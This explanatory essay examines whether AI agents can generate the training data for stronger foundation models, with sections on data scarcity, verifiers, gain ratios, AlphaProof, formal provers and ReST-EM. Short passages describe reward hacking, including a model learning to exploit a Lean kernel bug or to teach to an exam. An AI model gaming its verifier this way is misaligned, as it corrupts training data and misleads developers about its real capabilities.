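# Agents that generate training data for the next foundation model: the bootstrapping argument for AGI and the evidence

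## The argument that agents can supply the data for better models

The bootstrapping argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a claim about where AI developers will get their training data. They built today's leading models mostly from text that people wrote. According to the argument, AI agents can take over as the source: by acting in software, games and workplaces they will generate data for the next models, those models will make better agents, and enough turns of the cycle could carry AI to general intelligence. (AGI has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

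Developers already run versions of this cycle. The dispute is about its gains, which may fade after a few rounds, or may come more from extra computing power and human labour than from the cycle itself.

### The terms

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a text, using trillions of tokens. A token is a fragment of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. Later stages, called post-training, use much less data and shape how the model applies its knowledge.

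An agent is a model that runs in a loop: it acts, observes the result and acts again. A language model only emits text, so it needs ordinary code to turn that text into actions and feed the results back. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), calls this code the harness. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a proof checker, a game, a code repository or a kitchen. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, including the observations, reasoning, actions and outcome.

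An agent fixing a bug might read some files, edit one, run the tests, edit again after two of them fail, and rerun the tests, which then all pass. The resulting trajectory is a document that no person wrote, and the test results in it came from outside the model.

Another trajectory might record an hour of mistakes, so a verifier, which can be a program, a person or another model, has to judge the attempts before anyone trains on them. Developers can use its judgements in several ways. In rejection sampling, they generate many attempts and train only on those the verifier accepts. In reinforcement learning (RL), they convert the judgement into a number, called the reward, and training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. RL can also use failed attempts, by making the actions that led to them less likely.

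Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes it as routine at the major companies, which use their biggest models to train smaller and cheaper ones. A student model can improve a great deal this way without anyone learning how to build a model better than the teacher. This seriously complicates the bootstrapping argument, because there is no stronger model to train the best one.

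One pass of generating, judging and training is a round. The repeating cycle is the data loop.

### The argument and where it came from

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human data that can still improve a strong model is running short.
2. Agents that act in environments produce trajectories, and these contain information that existing text lacks.
3. Training on the trajectories that a verifier approves yields a better foundation model.
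4. The better model makes a better agent, which succeeds at harder tasks and so produces more valuable trajectories. The cycle returns to step 2.

The argument extrapolates to AGI by assuming that if agents keep generating data to train better models, across a wide enough range of tasks, the models will become more and more general.

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Software²* (Jiang, 2023), published in The Gradient, traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "artificial curiosity" and Jeff Clune's "AI-generating AI". The title plays on "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy's name for deep learning, in which software programs itself from examples that people must still supply for every new task. Jiang proposes systems that would find or generate their own training tasks, and argues that a model without a continuing supply of new and informative data will plateau. Which data is informative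 depends on the model, since data that improved an earlier version may not improve a later one. He also calls for diversity and some grounding in tasks that people care about, but worries that too much grounding would exclude odd tasks that lead to useful ones.

His example was a virtual assistant that controls a web browser. It would train partly in a simulated web, kept up to date with its experience on the real web. In 2023 this was mostly a sketch. Huang, Wake and colleagues (2024) observed in *Agent AI Towards a Holistic Intelligence* that agents still generally did not learn from continuous interaction with their environments, because they depended so heavily on pretrained models.

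*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton, is the best-known statement of the argument. It argues that the data source must improve as the agent does, and that any static procedure for generating synthetic data (data produced by models or programs) "will quickly become outstripped". For example, a weak model can learn from a script that generates arithmetic puzzles of one fixed difficulty, but once a model solves every puzzle, more of the same kind teach it nothing. An agent's own experience avoids this limit, at least in principle, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never saw. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

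Silver and Sutton add the condition that rewards must come from the consequences of an agent's actions. If a human expert rates a proposal without seeing its results, the agent can never find a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A person may still supply the reward if they are reporting an effect, such as how a cake tasted, rather than predicting it from the recipe.

By 2026 the cycle had become textbook material. Van Duijn and colleagues draw it as a diagram linking reasoning, acting and interacting, and say that producing new training data is one reason to build agents. Their examples are robot models that learn from sequences of actions, and societies of agents that learn from one another. The argument depends on the size of each effect, but the diagram shows only the direction.

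### How short is human data?

The usual evidence for step 1 is a forecast from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the effective stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). The effective stock includes only text good enough to train on and allows for several passes over it. If trends continue, they expect developers to be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). The stock would run out because demand for training data is growing so fast. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla said that data on the internet grows by about 7% a year, while the data used for training grows by 200%.

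The forecast deserves some caution because the same researchers have already revised it. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, and two years later they moved the date to 2028. They had found that carefully filtered web pages can beat curated collections of books and papers, which raised their estimate of the supply of high-quality text fivefold. They had also found that models can be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the research on repetition as showing that up to about four passes are close to lossless, after which the gains from extra computing power fall quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

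Running out of data would not stop progress at once. Developers could still train larger models on the same dataset, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could increase the computing power used in training by a further factor of up to 100 before progress plateaus. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects that finding enough data will be difficult but possible, using synthetic data and data from images, video and other media.

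The limits on what human text contains support step 1 more strongly than the limits on its quantity. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage. The internet has plenty of finished spreadsheets but very few step-by-step records of how an expert built one. More spreadsheets would not fill that gap, but trajectories might. Quality is limited too. Filtering and expert demonstrations can bring data up to the level of the best people, but somebody or something has to construct any data beyond that level. Silver and Sutton make the same point about discoveries, since no archive contains a theorem that nobody has yet proved. These limits on coverage and quality don't depend on when human text runs out.

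### Four assumptions

The argument holds only if four other conditions are also met. The verifier must judge the data reliably, the environments must be varied enough, skills from those environments must transfer to the general model, and further rounds must keep producing more than trivial gains.

Reliable judgement is easiest where checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. A model can generate many mathematics problems and solutions and keep only the ones that check out, which is why Transformer finds that synthetic data works fairly well in mathematics and coding. Repeated training on unchecked synthetic data can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. A flawed check can lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well with the verifier without doing what the task was meant to require. Silver and Sutton respond to the shortage of checkers by pointing to the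 many measurable signals in the world, such as costs, error rates and exam results. But an agent rewarded for a pupil's exam result may learn to teach to the exam. They foresee this and propose that users' feedback should adjust the reward over time, so that a small amount of human data steers a large amount of autonomous learning. That seems a reasonable design. It also keeps people in the loop, so their contribution belongs in any account of where the gains came from.

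The variety of environments is limited partly by the labour needed to build them. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the bottleneck. He warned that if you go too fast, "you'll just produce slop". If experts must design each new environment by hand, the shortage of human-written text becomes a shortage of human-written tasks. The bootstrapping loop avoids that shortage only if agents find or create worthwhile tasks themselves, much as Jiang hoped.

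A good agent may not lead to a more general model, because gains on some tasks may not transfer to others. Under Jiang's strict test, one model is more general than another if it beats the other on at least one task and matches it on all the rest, so a model that gains in coding but slips in translation fails. Forethought concedes that generalisation from RL still looks fairly limited, so developers might have to build environments for each task in a field. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that developers will need enormous numbers of expert trajectories for every skill.

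Forethought answers that trained networks generalise badly but learning algorithms generalise well. A network trained to master chess is hopeless at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, can train networks to master either game. AI systems doing AI research could therefore discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would carry over to law or medicine even if no particular skill did. This may well be right, but it applies to a loop in which AI systems improve the learning algorithm. The data loop changes only a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so transfer between skills still has to be demonstrated there.

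Saturation is to be expected because early rounds collect the easy successes, leaving tasks at which the agent never succeeds. Rejection sampling gets no data from those tasks. Beyond human level, better data also has to be made from scratch. Forethought accepts that this will slow progress but denies that it prevents acceleration. If every step takes, say, 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter will still get shorter. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the steps were already getting shorter, which is the point in dispute for the data loop.

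### The gain ratio

Suppose the first round raises a model's score by 10 points, and each later round gains r times as much as the round before it. The gains are then 10, 10r, 10r² and so on. If r is below 1, their total approaches 10/(1 − r), which is 20 points for r = 0.5 and 100 points for r = 0.9. If r is 1, every round adds another 10 points, and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

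| Gain ratio r | Gains in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 17.5 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | no limit |

After three rounds, a loop that is leveling off (r = 0.9) trails one that is accelerating (r = 1.1) by only six points, a gap that test noise could easily hide. Estimating r takes at least two rounds, because r compares two gains, and two rounds give only one ratio, which can't show whether r is changing.

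On a test with a maximum of 100%, gains must shrink as the score nears the top, regardless of how the underlying ability changes. So the points in the model are best read as steps on a scale with no maximum.

Changes in compute or human help between rounds can distort the measured ratio r. Suppose round 1 gains 10 points and round 2 gains another 10, but with twice the compute. The apparent ratio is 1. If the original amount of compute would have yielded only 5 points in round 2, the loop's own ratio is 0.5, and the extra compute accounts for the other 5 points. Human help distorts the ratio in the same way. Between rounds, people may write harder tasks, repair a verifier that the agent has learned to exploit, add new demonstrations or bring in a stronger teacher. These are sensible steps, but they add information that the loop did not produce. Measuring r therefore requires the same compute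 and human effort in every round, though neither has to be zero.

The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) impose the same condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where they define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They study a wider loop, in which better AI helps to find better algorithms, which in turn improve AI. They measure the loop's strength as an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Growth speeds up if the elasticity is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. Slowing growth need not hit a ceiling, so the small model above, with its constant r, is the more pessimistic of the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats data as an input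 that may run short, but cites work arguing that most algorithmic progress gets more out of existing data.

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-unit rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain per unit at around 9% since coding agents arrived, and rising. The 9% figure is a rough estimate for the whole research process and doesn't measure r for the data loop.

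*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a quantity closer to r, based on the reproduction number used in the study of epidemics. It is χa/σ, where a is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later development, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the data loop, a verifier that throws away good trajectories would lower χ, and running out of easy tasks would raise σ. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or more researchers speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a compounding loop. He also shows that a loop can rise above 1 for a while and then drop back as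 the remaining problems get harder, so a good r in early rounds doesn't guarantee a good r in later ones.

### Five questions for any case

A headline such as "model improves itself" can describe very different arrangements. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts any loop as self-improvement if it runs automatically and repeatedly once started, even if it includes teacher models or outside verifiers. That definition is fair for engineering purposes, but it includes systems whose gains come mostly from the teacher. Five questions separate the cases that support the bootstrapping argument from those that only appear to.

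1. Where did the tasks come from? If people wrote them all, the supply of human effort still limits the loop.
2. What judged the attempts? A proof checker, a learned reward model and a paying customer fail in different ways, and the answer determines how far to trust the data.
3. Which model did the developers train on the results? It may be the model that generated the data, a smaller student, a specialist for one domain, or the general foundation model that the argument requires.
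4. How many rounds did they run? With fewer than two there is no gain ratio to speak of.
5. What happened to the gains? They may have grown, held steady, shrunk or reversed, and they count towards r only so far as compute and human help stayed the same.

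## AlphaProof: formal proofs checked by a computer

The data loop worked in board games before anyone tried it on language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, plus an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would pick. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next search stronger. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports superhuman play in all three games within 24 hours. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that each game still needed its own network.

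AlphaProof applies the same method to mathematics. It first appeared in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* sixteen months later, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). No case is more favourable to the bootstrapping argument, because the verifier is close to perfect and there are nearly always more problems to try.

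### Lean and the training loop

The verifier is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A Lean proof has to include the routine steps that a journal proof leaves to the reader. It must derive everything from axioms or from theorems already proved in Lean, many of which are in a shared library called Mathlib. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step.

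Few people write proofs this way, so there was little human data to learn from. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Only the problems needed translating, since AlphaProof would find the proofs itself. A bad translation does little harm at this stage, because the result is often still a definite mathematical claim that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

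AlphaProof then treats each statement as a game. According to domrigby's *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, a position is an unfinished proof and a move is a tactic. A tactic is a Lean command that carries out one step, such as starting a proof by induction. Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split the goal into several smaller goals, all of which need proofs. Induction, for instance, requires proving the first case and the step from each case to the next. AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part, because the whole proof fails if any part can't be proved.

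Lean checks each proof the search completes, and the language model trains on those that pass. The stronger model can then solve harder problems. Training ran continuously for weeks before the 2024 Olympiad, without separate rounds.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof runs the loop again on that problem alone. It generates variations, tries to prove them, and trains on its successes until it can solve the original. If the problem is to prove something for all whole numbers, a variation might cover only the even ones or add a helpful assumption. The Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) puts the number of these variations in the millions. This part of AlphaProof looks most like bootstrapping, because the system makes its own tasks near the limit of its ability. But a person still chose the original problem, and the extra training is for one problem at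 a time.

### How much data did the loop produce?

The published figures are hard to compare because they are counts of different things. Besides the numbers from Google DeepMind and from Silver and Sutton, a Nature Asia press release (2025) gives a count of formal statements.

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made formal proofs at the start | about 100,000 | Silver and Sutton |
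| Problems in ordinary mathematical language | about 1 million | Google DeepMind |
| Statements translated into formal language | 80 million | Nature Asia |
| Formal proofs generated by AlphaProof | about 100 million | Silver and Sutton |

The second and third figures fit together if Gemini produced about 80 formal statements per problem on average. The last figure, a hundred million proofs, seems more likely to be Silver and Sutton's rounded count of formal statements, which are problems to solve, than a count of proofs. AlphaProof is unlikely to have solved all 80 million, so it could have produced a hundred million proofs only by proving many statements several times. Silver advised the AlphaProof project, so he was well placed to know the number, though their essay mentions it only in passing. In its announcement, Google DeepMind wrote only that AlphaProof had proved or disproved "millions"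 of problems.

Even a few million new proofs would outnumber the human ones by more than ten to one, so the shortage of human proofs no longer limited the loop. But the loop may still have needed human problems, because the 80 million statements seem to derive from a million informal ones, most of them presumably written by people.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each, for the world's best pre-university students. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, 21 of them from AlphaProof, which is a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The mathematicians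 Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the competition's rules.

The systems had some help. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, because at this stage a mistranslation would have mattered. Four of the problems also required an answer before there was anything to prove, for example "find all functions with this property". In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that co-author Wieser opened in 2025, a Lean user quotes the *Nature* paper on how the team handled this. The team gave the general model Gemini 1.5 Pro some hand-written examples and had it generate hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one every time, so AlphaProof's achievement was the proofs.

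The systems were also slow. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't give the number of chips, so the cost can't be calculated, but three days of computation for one school-level problem was clearly not cheap.

The announcement also doesn't include scores from earlier stages of training, so we can't estimate a gain ratio. The medal shows what level the loop reached, but not whether its gains were still growing or had nearly stopped.

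Dong-A Ilbo reports that for the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that works in ordinary language, instead of AlphaProof. It solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told the newspaper that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove everything in code, including any known theorem that Lean's library lacks, while Deep Think can cite the theorem. He expects AlphaProof to get faster as the library grows. The result suggests that a specialised loop with a perfect checker doesn't guarantee a lead over a general model, even in mathematics, though this wasn't a head-to-head test.

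### Why the checker matters so much

Suppose an agent proves a hard theorem once in 1,000 attempts, and its checker passes every correct proof but also 1% of the false ones. The 1,000 attempts then yield one correct proof and about ten false ones, so only 9% of the accepted data is correct. In general, if p is the agent's success rate and f is the fraction of failed attempts that the checker lets through, the correct share of the accepted data is

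p / (p + (1 − p)f).

On an easy problem, with p = 0.5, the same checker would give data that is 99% correct. A small checker error rate that is harmless early in training can therefore ruin the data later, when the agent moves on to problems it rarely solves. If f is zero, the accepted data is all correct, however hard the problems get.

Lean very rarely accepts a false proof. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. But Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* records a kernel bug, since fixed, that could have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. Such bugs matter more in training than in ordinary use, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs could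 learn to exploit them (reward hacking).

AlphaProof also benefited from its supply of problems. It could learn from a false statement by disproving it, and the translated problems varied widely in difficulty, so there were usually some it could only just solve. Solving those helped it solve harder ones. Most other fields have neither a checker this strict nor as many problems of graded difficulty.

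### Formal provers by late 2026

Provers soon surpassed the 2024 result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate competition. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

In January 2026 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of problem 728 on a well-known list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, working from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus in May, along with autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit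 that develops Lean. In 2024 AlphaProof needed a separate model to guess the answers. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) explains that Nexus can fill in parts of the statement itself, including whether a conjecture is true. The same paper tests another prover, h1, on six Erdős problems that Nexus had tackled. It solved five, but every attempt at the sixth hit Lean's time limits before checking could finish.

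By the autumn, the claims concerned some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with its results written in Lean. The Czech business site e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that about ten thousand cooperating agents found it in under four days. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept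 an incorrect proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it awards the prize for solving the problem, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to read, but Lean users checked it in about a day. A human judge would have become the bottleneck long before proofs reached that length. In mathematics, at least, a loop can verify data beyond human level, where the bootstrapping argument most depends on verification.

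It is harder to tell how much the data loop contributed to these results. Alpöge's announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he had used or whether it had trained on earlier verified proofs. The training of Mistral's Leanstral 1.5, a free prover released in July 2026, is better documented. According to LeMagIT's *Leanstral 1.5*, Mistral further trained its general model, Mistral Small 4, on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean material, including records of general-purpose models trying to prove theorems. Mistral then used reinforcement learning, in which the model submitted a proof, received Lean's error messages and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of budget. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* reports Mistral's claim that the model solves 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam competitions.

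Here a later model did train on agents' trajectories. But if stronger models wrote some of those trajectories, part of the gain is distillation. The resulting model is also a specialist in Lean, as is AlphaProof. Gemini supplied AlphaProof with translated problems and candidate answers. The bootstrapping argument depends on Gemini benefiting in return, but Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't describe any such benefit.

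### Where a proof checker can't help

Lean checks only that a proof is correct, so a loop that rewarded nothing but accepted proofs could fill its training data with trivia, such as proofs that 1,000,001 is odd. AlphaProof avoided this largely because it started from problems that people had thought worth posing. Systems that write their own problems, such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero, need another way to select worthwhile ones. Checking keeps the data accurate but doesn't ensure variety, so e15 is only half right to call verified proofs ideal fuel for new models and a way around model collapse. A million correct proofs of nearly the same theorem would still leave a model with very little variety.

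Lean also certifies only the statement it receives. Someone has to confirm that the formal version means what mathematicians intended, because a subtle mistake can make a hard problem easy. Lean's approval doesn't show whether a proof contains an idea that people can use elsewhere. According to e15, after OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical preprints in October 2026, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding. One can reject that boycott and still accept that Lean has this limitation.

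The main difficulty outside mathematics is that few kinds of work have a checker. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement-learning agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not progress to open-ended ones. They count AlphaProof among the signs that this is about to change. But a theorem in Lean is about as closed as a problem can be, so AlphaProof is better evidence of how well reinforcement learning works on closed problems. Software is a partial exception to the lack of checkers, because Lean can be used to prove that a program meets its specification. Leanstral found five previously unknown bugs when Mistral ran it on 57 open-source projects. However, someone still has to write the specification, and nobody knows how to do that for work such as a good legal brief.

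When a problem has a known final answer, a program can check a solution by comparing answers, and ReST-EM retrains language models on the solutions that match. This method can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and it doesn't work for proofs, which have no final number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) instead trains a language model as a verifier to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

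The same model learns both to write proofs and to find faults in them. Training rewards it for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before it submits them. A second layer, which the paper calls meta-verification, checks the verifier's criticisms, because language models asked to find errors sometimes invent them. A better verifier trains a better prover, whose proofs are harder to judge. DeepSeek uses extra computation to label these proofs automatically, then trains the verifier on them without human annotators. The paper reports strong performance on competition problems and presents research-level mathematics as a hope for the future.

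This is a serious answer to the shortage of checkers because the design doesn't require a formal language, but it brings back the error rate f. In the earlier example, a 1% error rate left only 9% of the accepted proofs correct. If every proof had to pass two checks whose mistakes were independent, f would fall to 0.01% and the correct share would rise to 91%. But two checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent. Meta-verification removes false alarms but doesn't address errors that the verifier never notices. A flaw that the model overlooks every time will pass any number of its own checks, and training on the accepted proofs will then teach it to repeat the mistake.

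## ReST-EM: language models retrained on their own correct answers

The simplest data loop for a language model needs only questions with known answers, so nobody has to write out solutions. The model attempts each question several times, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. Developers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on those attempts, and the improved model tries the questions again.

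ReST-EM, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, is a well-documented version of this loop. Its models are long out of date, but every round used the same questions and the same number of attempts, so one can estimate a gain ratio without first subtracting the effects of extra computing power or human help.

### STaR, the forerunner

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what they believed was the first method for a pretrained language model to improve itself repeatedly with its own output. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples, then had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and used the resulting model to write the next batch of reasoning.

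A model in this loop trains only on questions it can already answer, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a method they called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then deleted this hint from the training example, so that it looked as if the model had solved the question without help.

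On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, STaR reached 72.5%. GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning, and a GPT-3 model thirty times larger scored 73.0% after the same kind of training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, STaR scored only 10.7% after more than 40 rounds, against 5.8% for direct fine-tuning. One likely reason for the weaker result is that STaR had fewer correct solutions to learn from. The final model had trained on 87% of the CommonsenseQA training questions but only 29% of those in GSM8K.

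The higher percentage is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess is right on one in five CommonsenseQA questions. Suppose a model reasons soundly 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. Then only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%, of the accepted reasoning is sound, by the formula in the section on AlphaProof. With yes-or-no questions, the figure falls to 18%. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

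### The two steps of ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped rationalization because in early tests it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Instead, they sampled more attempts from models in Google's PaLM 2 family. STaR had taken one unaided attempt per question, while ReST-EM took 32 at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. People had written the problems, answers and test cases.

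Each round has two steps.

1. **Generate.** The current model writes its solutions. A program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, by comparing the final answer with the answer key for MATH or by running test cases for APPS. At most ten correct solutions per problem go into the training set, so that easy problems don't swamp it.
2. **Improve.** The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the correct solutions, stopping when its score on a separate validation set stops rising. The result generates the next round's solutions.

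The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates two steps of this kind. The second step maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) log p_θ(y | x) ],

where x is a problem, y is a sampled solution, r is the reward, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that solution. E means the average over the round's samples. A wrong solution has r = 0 and drops out, so training simply makes the correct solutions more probable. This is rejection sampling. Most RL updates the model continually, whereas ReST-EM collects a whole batch from a fixed model, which makes it easier to run on large ones.

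The objective also suggests why later rounds might add little. If the model had unlimited samples and fit them perfectly, then after one round it would produce only the correct solutions it produced before, in the same proportions. A second round would change nothing, because there would be no wrong solutions left to remove. In practice samples are limited, so a later round can help if training on some problems has taught the model to solve others that it had failed. The gain ratio therefore depends on how well the model generalises from one problem to another.

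### Where the gains stopped

On MATH, the largest model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41.0% on unseen test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Singh and colleagues put its total improvement at 6.34 points. If that total runs from the model before ReST-EM to the third round, the first two rounds together added about 5.4 points. Gains of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9 points would fit these figures, with each gain about half the previous one. At that rate, all further rounds together would add only another 0.9 points.

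This estimate is rough, because part of a 0.9-point gain could be random variation between fine-tuning runs. In a separate test, the score fell slightly when the researchers raised the number of training problems from 2,000 to 4,000, and they took the drop as a sign of such variation.

They also tested whether repeated rounds were needed. They had the original PaLM 2-L write three times as many solutions per problem and fine-tuned it once on the correct ones, which gave a score of 40.3%. On the same assumption about the starting score, this single round with more samples produced about three quarters of the total gain, and repeating the cycle added the last 1.6 points. The better model does seem to have written better data, as the bootstrapping argument requires, but the effect was small.

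Most of the improvement on APPS, a coding test, came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate coding test. Scores on the training problems kept rising linearly. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model was learning the particular problems rather than how to program. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, so a model trained on it would overfit sooner. Generating more solutions to the same problems is a poor substitute for adding new problems, which in ReST-EM had to come from people.

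Other results gave the bootstrapping argument more support. The researchers trained one model on human-written solutions to about 5,000 MATH problems and another on model-written solutions to the same problems, using one solution per problem in both cases. The second did better, perhaps because the model's own solutions were closer to how it already wrote. Self-training also helped the larger model slightly more than the smaller one (6.34 points against 5.94 on MATH), although high scores are usually harder to raise. But the smaller model improved more when trained on the larger model's solutions than on its own, so distillation is the better choice when a stronger model is available.

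The training did not make the models narrower in any obvious way. Neither the MATH-trained nor the APPS-trained model got much worse on any task in Big-Bench Hard, a varied set of 23 reasoning tasks. Training on MATH also raised scores on GSM8K, though the two benchmarks are similar, so this is modest evidence for transfer. Restarting from the original model in each round probably helped prevent narrowing. When Singh and colleagues instead kept training the previous round's model, it did about as well on APPS but substantially worse on HumanEval.

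### Why hard problems supply little data

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures below use ReST-EM's 32 attempts per mathematics problem.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average correct solutions in 32 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 97% |
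| 1% | 0.32 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 3% |

More sampling can turn up correct solutions to hard problems, but it takes a lot of compute. Five attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution when the success rate is 50%, but about 3,000 are needed when it is 0.1%. The rare successes are also the least trustworthy, by the same formula as for STaR's lucky guesses.

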